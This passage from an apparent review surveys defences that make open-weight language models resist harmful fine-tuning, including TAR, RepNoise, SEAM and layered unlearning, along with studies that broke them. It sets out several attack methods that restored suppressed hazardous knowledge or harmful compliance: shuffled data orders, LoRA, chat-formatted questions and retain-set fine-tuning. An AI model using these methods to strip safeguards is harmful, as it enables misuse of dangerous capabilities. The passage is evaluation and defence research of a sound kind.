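Maheri and colleagues use rescaling and similar transformations, which change the weights but not the outputs, to defend against a different attack. An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can compare the two models' weights to infer which data the developer removed.

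WARP hides this difference by adding an extra update to the weights during unlearning. At each layer, it finds the directions that the retain data's inputs mostly occupy and removes them from this update. It then uses the remaining directions to move the weights further from their original values and make the model's loss less sensitive to the forget set. In the toy example, the remaining directions would be those with a very small a.

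Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 percentage points, and for three methods it rose slightly. Attackers who could see the weights became worse at telling forgotten images from images the model had never trained on. For one method, their score fell from 0.66 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

WARP is evidence against the claim that moving weights further from their original values must reduce capability. It doesn't show that the extra distance makes unlearning harder to reverse, because Maheri and colleagues tested privacy attacks and left reversal to future work. Rescaling the weights alone would leave all the suppressed knowledge in place, so the distance it adds is not a sign that the knowledge was removed.

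### From image classifiers to language models

Some of Siddiqui and colleagues' findings clearly hold for language models, which also recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on retain data, while models that never had the material recover much less. Linear mode connectivity carries over badly to language models. Chen and colleagues tested 42 language models unlearned with FRP, RMU, NPO or gradient difference, and found zero barrier between each one and the original, so the test couldn't distinguish resistant models from fragile ones.

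In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) studied how a language model changes as its weights move in a straight line from the original to the unlearned ones. For much of the way, the model may behave almost like the original, and strong forgetting appears only near certain points. It also tends to stop repeating text word for word before it loses the underlying knowledge. Equal distances therefore don't produce equal forgetting, even along a single line.

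They also traced curved paths between pairs of unlearned models. On one path between two RMU models, accuracy on the forget and retain data hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, ideally zero, swung between −100 and +100. Neighbouring models with similar scores on ordinary tests can therefore differ greatly in what an attacker can learn from them.

Raw distances are also hard to compare between models of different sizes. The noise in Weight Distortion moved each of ResNet-18's weights by about 0.02, for a total distance of about 66. Chen and colleagues' noise moved each affected Qwen weight by only 0.004, but the total distance was 404 because Qwen has many more weights.

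Rounding the weights of an unlearned language model to fewer bits can bring back forgotten knowledge, but Siddiqui and colleagues saw no such recovery in their image classifiers. They suggest that the results differ because unlearning changes each weight in a language model so little that many may round to the same values as before.

The best evidence that distance itself matters in transformers, the type of network behind language models, comes from an experiment with a small artificial grammar. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences that followed a known set of rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they continued to represent those rules correctly for orders of magnitude more steps, until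 the slow drift of the weights wore the representations away.

Weight decay made this loss happen sooner, and a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented it. Because the forgetting task stayed the same, the penalty is a direct test of whether closeness to the original weights matters. The result also fits Catastrophic Forgetting on CIFAR-10, where one pass of training with weight decay had no effect but 100 passes gave real resistance. The setups differ somewhat, since Luo and colleagues used no explicit forget loss.

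*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence than it seems to for a link between distance and resistance without a loss of capability. Its method, REPO, makes language models less toxic by training them so that a small classifier can no longer tell their representations of toxic text from those of harmless text. REPO moved the weights further than DPO or NPO did, and Gemma-2B's MMLU score stayed at about 42%.

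After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, the REPO model was still less toxic than the DPO model, with scores of 0.108 and 0.169. But REPO had started lower, and the attack raised the two scores by almost the same amount (0.025 and 0.023). On a separate set of prompts, REPO's score rose less, by 0.042 compared with 0.060. REPO also used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's on this model, which may explain some of its extra distance from the original weights.

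*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method closer to a language-model version of Weight Distortion. It mixes random noise into a copy of an unlearned model's weights, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise made the final model more resistant to relearning, but restoring performance on the retain set took proportionally more computation. The tradeoff was mainly between resistance and computation, because training continued until the copy had recovered its abilities.

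These results suggest that distance is useful mainly as a warning when it is small. If unlearning has barely changed a model's weights, and the model still behaves normally on other text, a developer should expect fine-tuning to reverse the unlearning. A large distance is much less informative, because adding random noise or rescaling the weights can produce one without removing any knowledge.

This weakens the closeness argument's step from distance to capability. Retrained models resist relearning while keeping their accuracy, and their weights are much closer to the original than those of pruned models that resist less. A developer can't use weight distance to predict whether a safeguard will last or how much capability the model must lose.

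## How tamper-resistant training works

Tamper-resistant training directly trains a model's safeguard to withstand attacks. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks whether the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original's weights so that the next attack recovers less of the suppressed capability. TAR, the most resistant method in the tests by Che and colleagues, works this way. Moving a model's weights far from their original values is an unreliable way to make a safeguard last.

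### TAR's training loop

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to withstand fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge they use Random Mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its representations of hazardous text with those vectors at every layer. A cross-entropy term on harmless text protects the model's other abilities.

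TAR then repeats the following round, 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked copy, on hazardous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
3. Measure the retain loss of the model that has not been attacked, on harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and use both losses to update the model's weights.

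For the biology safeguard, the simulated attackers trained the model on hazardous biology text, or on harmless text followed by hazardous text. Running a separate attack of every length would have been slow, so Tamirisa and colleagues paused at intervals during a single attack and treated each pause as the end of a shorter attack.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

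λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The two coefficients weight the losses against each other. Tamirisa and colleagues kept λ_retain at 1 and set λ_TR to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry.

The retain loss applies to the model that users would download, and the tamper-resistance loss applies to the model an attacker would end up with. The objective doesn't require the attacked model to keep its general ability.

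### What the retain term anchors to

TAR's retain loss adds cross-entropy to a distance between representations:

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here L_LM is the cross-entropy on a harmless text x, h_θ(x) is the model's representation of x, and h_ref(x) is the representation in a frozen reference model. Tamirisa and colleagues are inconsistent about the reference model. Their formula uses the model with the initial safeguard, but their step-by-step algorithm uses the original model.

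The choice of anchor could matter because the initial safeguard alone lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7%. Anchoring to the safeguarded model would tend to preserve that loss, while anchoring to the original model would tend to reverse it. In one run with both stages of training, MMLU accuracy ended at 62.5%, so the second stage can evidently recover part of the loss. The cross-entropy term could account for this recovery with either anchor.

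### Why TAR uses a first-order approximation

To lower the tamper-resistance loss, the training program has to estimate how a small change to the starting weights would affect the weights after an attack. For an attack of one step with step size η,

attack(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

and the derivative of the result with respect to θ is I − ηH. I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. For 64 steps, the exact derivative is a product of 64 such matrices. In a model with 8 billion weights, each would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. There are ways to avoid writing the matrices out, but the program would still have to work backwards through the whole attack.

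TAR replaces the entire product with the identity matrix. It calculates the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights, as if any change to the starting weights would produce the same change in the attacked weights.

The first-order gradient treats every change to the weights as if fine-tuning left it intact. In the earlier single-direction example for weight distance, each fine-tuning step multiplied a displacement by 0.9 in one direction and by 0.999 in another. After 64 steps, about 0.1% of the displacement remains in the first direction and 94% in the second. An exact gradient would give more weight to the second direction because changes there last. TAR can still find lasting changes by trial and error, since every round attacks the updated weights.

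### Why the loss for knowledge is entropy

An obvious way to hinder an attacker is to maximise the attacker's loss. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used this approach in an earlier defence based on simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training can diverge because cross-entropy has no upper limit. They also found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply during the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again.

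They instead maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text:

entropy = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each as the next token. Cross-entropy can be high when the model is confident in a wrong token, but entropy reaches its maximum only when every token has the same probability. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. With entropy as the loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step instead of only at the beginning.

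The effect also lasted beyond the 64 attack steps simulated in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps on hazardous biology text, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the correct next token. Simulating longer attacks in training made the resistance last longer but took more computation. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training data in different orders, the resistance was consistent for about 500 steps and then began to vary.

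For refusals, the training uses a different loss, taken from direct preference optimisation. This loss rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

### How much resistance TAR gained and how much capability it lost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Each attack lasted 500 steps. The MMLU scores leave out subjects close to the suppressed one, and the scores after attacks are averages.

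| | MMLU, original → TAR | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR kept average accuracy much closer to guessing than RMU did, but MMLU fell by 10.6 points on average. TAR's resistance also varied, and it was weaker than average against some attacks that used LoRA or learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

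TAR's resistance depends partly on whether the developer anticipated the attack. An earlier version failed against attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous text, which raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a similar attack to the training loop cut that accuracy to 29.7% and lowered the average accuracy across all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can repair a known weakness this way only before publishing the weights.

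Several further runs on biology help to show where the capability went:

| | MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attacks | WMDP-Bio after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard does little to stop fine-tuning, so the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. But without the initial safeguard, the model still answers 47.3% of the questions correctly, and attacking it makes it worse at hazardous biology, so an attacker would do better to use it as it is.

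The last two rows are especially useful for the closeness argument because they use the same method and data and suppress biology almost equally before attacks. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 while λ_retain stays at 1 reduces the relative weight of the retain loss. This made the model more resistant and less capable, as the fourth premise predicts. The version with λ_TR = 1 already had most of the resistance and had lost only 4.8 MMLU points. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered MMLU by another 7.8 points but reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy after attacks by only 4.7 points.

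This is compatible with Deeb and Roger's finding that lowering RMU's retain coefficient didn't make its unlearning last. RMU's forget loss only suppresses knowledge in the current model, so increasing its relative weight doesn't necessarily make the suppression last. TAR's tamper-resistance loss measures what happens after fine-tuning, so increasing its weight is much more likely to produce lasting resistance.

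TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning on 541 examples of compliance, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 and 84.8% for the RR model. TAR lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. It also made the model easier to jailbreak before any tampering, raising the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%.

### How TAR's developers justify the loss

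Tamirisa and colleagues regard the lost capability as a trade-off, like the accuracy that image classifiers lose when developers train them to withstand adversarial inputs. They note that the refusal model's MT-Bench score of 6.3 is higher than that of some fairly capable open models, and conclude that its benign capabilities are largely intact. This seems generous, because a company deciding whether to apply TAR to Llama-3 would compare the result with Llama-3, which scores 8.1.

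The main results for hazardous knowledge measure general ability with MMLU alone, which may understate how much ability the model loses. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested had lost much more on MT-Bench than on MMLU.

Failed attacks on a TAR model also tend to leave it with low general accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues find this acceptable because they consider preserving the model's abilities during an attack to be the attacker's responsibility. They acknowledge that honest users could also end up with a less accurate model if their fine-tuning data happened to contain some of the hazardous material.

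The safeguarded models could still learn from clean data. After two passes through economics texts, the biology-safeguarded model's accuracy on MMLU economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This fine-tuning was gentler than the simulated attacks, with a learning rate at most a tenth as high. Without the same test on the original model, it is hard to tell how much TAR reduced the model's ability to learn.

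### Cheaper substitutes for a simulated attack

TAR is slow because each round includes up to 64 steps of fine-tuning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated attack with a single worst-case change to the weights. They use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique, and minimise

[maximum of ℓ_f(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

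Here ℓ_f is the forget loss, ℓ_r is the retain loss, and δ is a change to the weights of length at most ρ. For a small ρ, the change that increases the forget loss most is a step of length ρ along its gradient, so the first term is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖. Training therefore favors weights where the forget loss is low and flat, so that small changes in any direction barely weaken the safeguard. As in TAR, the retain loss applies to the weights before the simulated tampering.

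Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO on Zephyr-7B. WMDP-Bio accuracy was 26% before attacks with or without SAM. Fine-tuning on 20 forget-set examples raised accuracy to 43% without SAM and 30% with it. With 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% without SAM and 55% with it. SAM slowed the recovery, but 60 examples still restored most of the lost accuracy. One reason may be that ρ was only 0.01, so training protected a very small region around the released weights.

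The technique also helps image classifiers resist relearning. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares unlearning with and without a variant of SAM on CIFAR-100, measuring how much accuracy on the forget set rises after one pass of relearning. The rise was smaller with the variant in 17 of 18 comparisons, though only by about one percentage point for models unlearned with random labels.

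Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) simulates neither an attack nor a worst-case change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, keep an ordinary unlearning loss, including its retain term, and add a penalty calculated on a harmless task:

ℓ_u(θ) + λ · (slope of the harmless task's loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

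The number w multiplies the model's outputs. If the slope is zero, making the outputs slightly larger or smaller wouldn't improve performance on the task. The penalty is meant to make fine-tuning on harmless data affect the safeguard less. But it doesn't guarantee this, because a model can have a slope of zero and still have a lot to learn from the task.

Adding ILU to RMU made the unlearning more resistant to fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used school maths problems for the penalty, then fine-tuned the models on six harmless tasks, five of which had not been used in training. WMDP-Bio accuracy, averaged over the tasks and three points during fine-tuning, was 58% for RMU alone and 35% for RMU with ILU.

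The direction in which the weights moved may explain this. Fine-tuning a model unlearned with NPO moved its weights partly back along the path unlearning had taken, with a cosine similarity of −0.41 between the two movements. With ILU added, the similarity was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights nearly at right angles to that path and undid little of the unlearning. In terms of the toy example, ILU seems to place the safeguard in directions in which harmless training barely moves the weights.

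An attacker with hazardous data did better. Fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set brought accuracy to 64% for RMU, 46% for RMU with ILU and 40% for RMU with SAM. The same experiments compared ILU with TAR only after fine-tuning on harmless data. On Llama-3-8B, both limited average WMDP accuracy to 30%, but ILU took about two hours to train and TAR took about five days.

### Spreading the safeguard through the model and the data

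A safeguard is easier to remove if it depends on one small part of the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to prevent this with RepNoise, which changes representations at every layer. Its loss is

L_LM on harmless text + α · noise loss − β · L_LM on harmful text

The first term in the training loss is the retain term, which is ordinary cross-entropy. The last term raises the model's loss on harmful answers. The noise loss measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, so lowering it should remove information the model could use to produce those answers.

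The noise loss made a large difference. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers raised its average harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.74. A model defended with only the other two terms reached 0.70, and one defended with all three reached 0.12. Both defended models had the same retain term, so its presence can't explain why only one of the safeguards failed.

The early layers were essential to RepNoise. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during RepNoise training, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score to 0.73. With the full defence, the score after the same attack was 0.08.

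They also found that RepNoise could fail against stronger attacks, and that training it on one set of harmful questions did not reliably protect the model against another. Che and colleagues reversed their biology version of RepNoise with short attacks.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divide the forget set instead of the model. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses all the forgotten material. Fine-tuning on a few forgotten facts can then remove the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

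Layered unlearning tries to build several inhibitors by splitting the forget set into parts, here A, B and C:

| Stage | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the usual retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the usual retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | the usual retain set |

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, which requires an inhibitor specific to A. An attacker who later trains on C may remove the inhibitor from the third stage but leave the earlier ones in place.

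Qian and colleagues tested this with RMU on WMDP. Fine-tuning on questions from C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26% after layered RMU. Layering did not protect in the other direction, as fine-tuning on A raised accuracy on C to 50% with layering and 45% without it. An attacker who used raw text from C instead of questions recovered more of A, reaching 36% accuracy with layering and 50% without it.

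In the first stage of layering, the retain loss preserves B and C, which is meant to make the suppression of A harder to reverse. This role is unexpected because, under the closeness argument, preservation is a source of weakness. JensUn++ also relied on a demanding retain set, and in both methods the choice of what to preserve seems to help the safeguard last.

### Models that collapse under harmful fine-tuning

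A developer can also let an attacker retrain the model but make the result useless. Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing models" for models that are hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still work for their intended purpose. Later designs try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability.

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this by setting two gradients against each other. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by approximately

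−η · (g_a · g_b)

SEAM minimises the cosine similarity between the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses so that they point in opposite directions. A training step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the harmless loss. SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

To preserve usefulness, SEAM uses a cross-entropy loss on refusals to harmful requests instead of an ordinary retain loss on harmless text. Harmless text enters only through g_b. Wang, Zhu and Wang found that the refusal loss preserved general ability better than training on the harmless data. Without the refusal loss, the model's general performance was close to guessing even before an attack.

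In one test, researchers applied SEAM to Llama-2-7B using seven categories of harm, then attacked the model with data from seven others. The strongest attack left an undefended model with a harmfulness score of 77.5% and an average of 48.9% on four general benchmarks. The SEAM model scored 0% for harmfulness and 26.6% on the benchmarks, so it was harmless because it could do very little.

The weakest attack in the same test was more successful. It left the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a benchmark average of 49.7%. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised when its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its benchmark average exceeds 30%, so this attack narrowly succeeded by their definition.

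*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar trap that is closer to TAR in structure. During training, the method simulates one harmful update and adjusts the starting weights so that the updated model would lose its general abilities. In tests, this collapse began under harmful fine-tuning but not under fine-tuning on harmless data alone.

### Who bears the capability cost

These designs differ in whether they weaken the model for everyone or only for an attacker. The figures below come from different models and benchmarks, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

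| Method | Where the retain term applies | General ability before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| TAR (biology) | The model before the simulated attack | MMLU 67.3% → 54.7% |
| RepNoise | The current model, on harmless text | MMLU 46% → 45% |
| NPO with SAM | The weights before the worst-case change | MMLU 42%, compared with 44% for NPO alone |
| RMU with ILU | The current model, as in RMU | MMLU 57.6%, compared with 57.5% for RMU alone |
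| Layered RMU | Harmless text and, at first, material to be forgotten later | Qian and colleagues allowed a drop of up to 10% |
| SEAM | Refusals to harmful requests | Average of four benchmarks 51.6% → 50.8% |

TAR substantially reduces the model's capability before any attack, which affects every user of the released model. Layered RMU reduces it less. Both NPO figures are also far below the roughly 58% that Zephyr-7B scores on MMLU without a safeguard, and adding SAM accounts for only two points of the difference.

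RepNoise and ILU cause little measured loss of capability before an attack, and neither is designed to damage the attacker's model. However, RepNoise failed when the harmful data changed, and ILU was much less resistant to training on forget-set data than to training on harmless tasks. Both methods would be strong counterexamples to the fourth premise if they had resisted varied attacks with hazardous data.

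SEAM and CTRAP try to make the model lose capability only for attackers, while TAR in effect reduces it for ordinary users too. Limiting the loss to attackers changes the fourth premise, which leaves open when a model has to lose capability. A self-destructing model could be fully capable for ordinary users and still prevent an attacker from obtaining a capable harmful model.

Whether attackers can avoid the collapse is therefore crucial. One obvious way to try is to mix harmless data into the attack. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SEAM kept its general ability at 50.8%, so the model didn't collapse. Its harmfulness score still reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Wang, Zhu and Wang leave open whether SEAM would withstand attacks designed to teach the model a specific harmful task while preserving its other abilities.

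## What tamper-resistant training costs, and whether the resistance holds

Training Llama-3-8B with TAR to protect its biology safeguard lowers its MMLU accuracy by about 13 points. That might be acceptable if the safeguard lasts. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the durability of TAR and RepNoise by fine-tuning the models that the defences' developers had released. Both defences are supposed to stop this kind of attack. The tests often repeated the developers' own attacks with one small change.

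### Repeating the original attacks

In the original tests of RepNoise, the attack code used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but some runs did far more damage than others. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the most damaging result. If an attack succeeds one time in four, an attacker who tries five times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

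The table lists the changes that altered the verdict. The TAR figures are for WMDP-Bio, on which the original Llama-3 scores about 70%.

| Change to the evaluation | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, most successful of five runs | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | Almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates |
| Shuffled data, most successful of five runs | TAR | Near guessing in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Above 60% in all three |
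| A widely used fine-tuning library in place of the developers' code | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | As harmful as the undefended model |
| Questions in chat format, with no fine-tuning | TAR, first release | About 25% | Above 45% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | RepNoise | – | Most of the harmful behaviour returned |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set for 1,000 steps | TAR | – | Most of the accuracy returned |

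The average that Tamirisa and colleagues reported also gave little weight to TAR's weakest point. They found that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but only 2 of their 28 attacks at the time used LoRA. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and 2 raise it to 65%, the average is still only about 30%. An attacker would choose LoRA, which also needs fewer computing resources.

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. Enormous gradients made the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps, and the large updates that followed probably broke the model. An attack with steadier early steps recovered most of the accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy loss partly to keep TAR from relying on such an early spike, but some of the released model's resistance apparently came from one.

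These results help answer whether a TAR model still holds the hazardous knowledge, which Che and colleagues' tests left open. The first release clearly did, since changing the format of the questions recovered a good part of it without changing the weights. With the second release, training on the retain set, which shouldn't contain the answers, recovered most of the knowledge. TAR is therefore a partial exception to the third premise of the closeness argument, because the knowledge survived but the short attacks that undid RR almost completely had little effect on TAR.

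### What the developers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms and traced each to a fault. The retain set for the first release had accidentally included a lot of hazardous biology. After they cleaned it and retrained the model, the weakness to chat format disappeared, as Qi and colleagues confirmed. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks repeated only data orders from TAR's training.

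They now average each attack over three seeds and claim consistent resistance for 500 steps, whereas the earlier version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000. An average over three seeds is still weak evidence about the worst case. Their note on the corrections doesn't discuss recovery from the retain set.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had already warned that high learning rates can defeat RepNoise, but Qi and colleagues mostly used rates within the range it was supposed to withstand. They also found that about three-quarters of the questions in the original RepNoise test had appeared in both the defence's training data and the attacker's. The original results are therefore little evidence of how the defence handles new questions.

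### Abilities that TAR damaged

On a wider range of tests than MMLU alone, Qi and colleagues found much larger losses in the second TAR release:

| Test | Original Llama-3 | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
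| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss this kind of loss.

The model also wrote nonsense in reply to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless biology questions and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when text is less predictable. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama-3, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the second. Removing biology from the retain set seems to have fixed the weakness to chat format but damaged the model's ability to answer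 ordinary biology questions.

The last two rows show that the TAR model answered more harmful requests on other subjects than the original did, probably because the training weakened Llama-3's ordinary refusal behavior.

Even these scores somewhat overstate TAR's performance, because Qi and colleagues ran the tests with and without a marker at the start of the text and reported the better result. The TAR model's scores depended heavily on this marker, while the original model's barely changed. This may partly explain why Che and colleagues measured a much lower MT-Bench score for TAR, equivalent to 1.2 out of 10.

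A defence can also increase the computation a model needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes one that slows harmful fine-tuning, but applying it to every layer can double that computation.

### TamperBench and the defended models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had released:

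- RR
- TAR
- CRL, which extends RR
- LAT, the adversarial training that Che and colleagues tested in combination with RMU
- ReFAT, which simulates attacks that remove the model's ability to refuse

They attacked each model in nine ways. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representations as it ran.

The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a test that rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Answers score higher if they comply with the request and are specific and convincing. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

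This condition is needed because a model can look dangerous even after losing much of its capability. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. That version complied with harmful requests but probably couldn't have given much useful help.

Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 and the CRL version 0.87. TAR had the lowest harmfulness of the defended models, at about 0.76, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for 8 points of that difference. RR, LAT and ReFAT brought no clear improvement.

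The 10% limit is relative to each model's starting score. An attack on the undefended Llama-3 had to leave it with at least 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, but an attack on TAR only had to leave it with 0.16. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 0.16 isn't far above guessing. The attacked TAR model would readily answer harmful requests, but many of its answers might be wrong. TAR's lost capability therefore reduces the danger, but it reduces the model's value to honest users just as much.

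In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. A defence can evidently remove nearly all of a model's measured ability while adding very little resistance. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

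Some of the measured capability loss may come from poorly chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster (another of the seven defences) and a version of TAR against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. In five of six cases, the tuned defence reduced capability less than the default one did. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster also cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But a full-strength attack raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 with every version, tuned or not.

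Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred at best. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences trained against fine-tuning can also fail against modifications simpler than fine-tuning.

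### Telling a resistant model from a damaged one

A low score on hazardous questions after an attack may mean that the safeguard held, or only that the model was damaged before or during the attack.

Testing the model's written answers before the attack will reveal most existing damage.

Attacking an equally damaged model without tamper-resistant training also helps test whether damage alone explains the resistance. If it did, this model would resist too. Che and colleagues' gradient difference model is a rough control of this kind, since it was about as bad at conversation as the TAR model but far easier to reverse.

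After a failed attack, researchers should test general ability again. If it has collapsed, the attack may have failed only because the training became unstable, and a more careful attacker might succeed. This happened with TAR. (For a self-destructing defence such as SEAM, collapse is the intended result.)

Finally, they can check for a loss of plasticity by fine-tuning the safeguarded model and the original on the same harmless new subject.

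### A single score for the whole attack

Most evaluations test a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also test it along the way, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each test they calculate

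score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where t is the number of steps so far. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of this score over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided the area by the length of the attack, which makes the TRI the average score over the attack. Multiplying safety and capability at each step, before averaging, prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

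Consider two invented models. Model A is safe but weak throughout, and model B is capable but soon loses its safety.

| Step | A: safety | A: capability | A: score | B: safety | B: capability | B: score |
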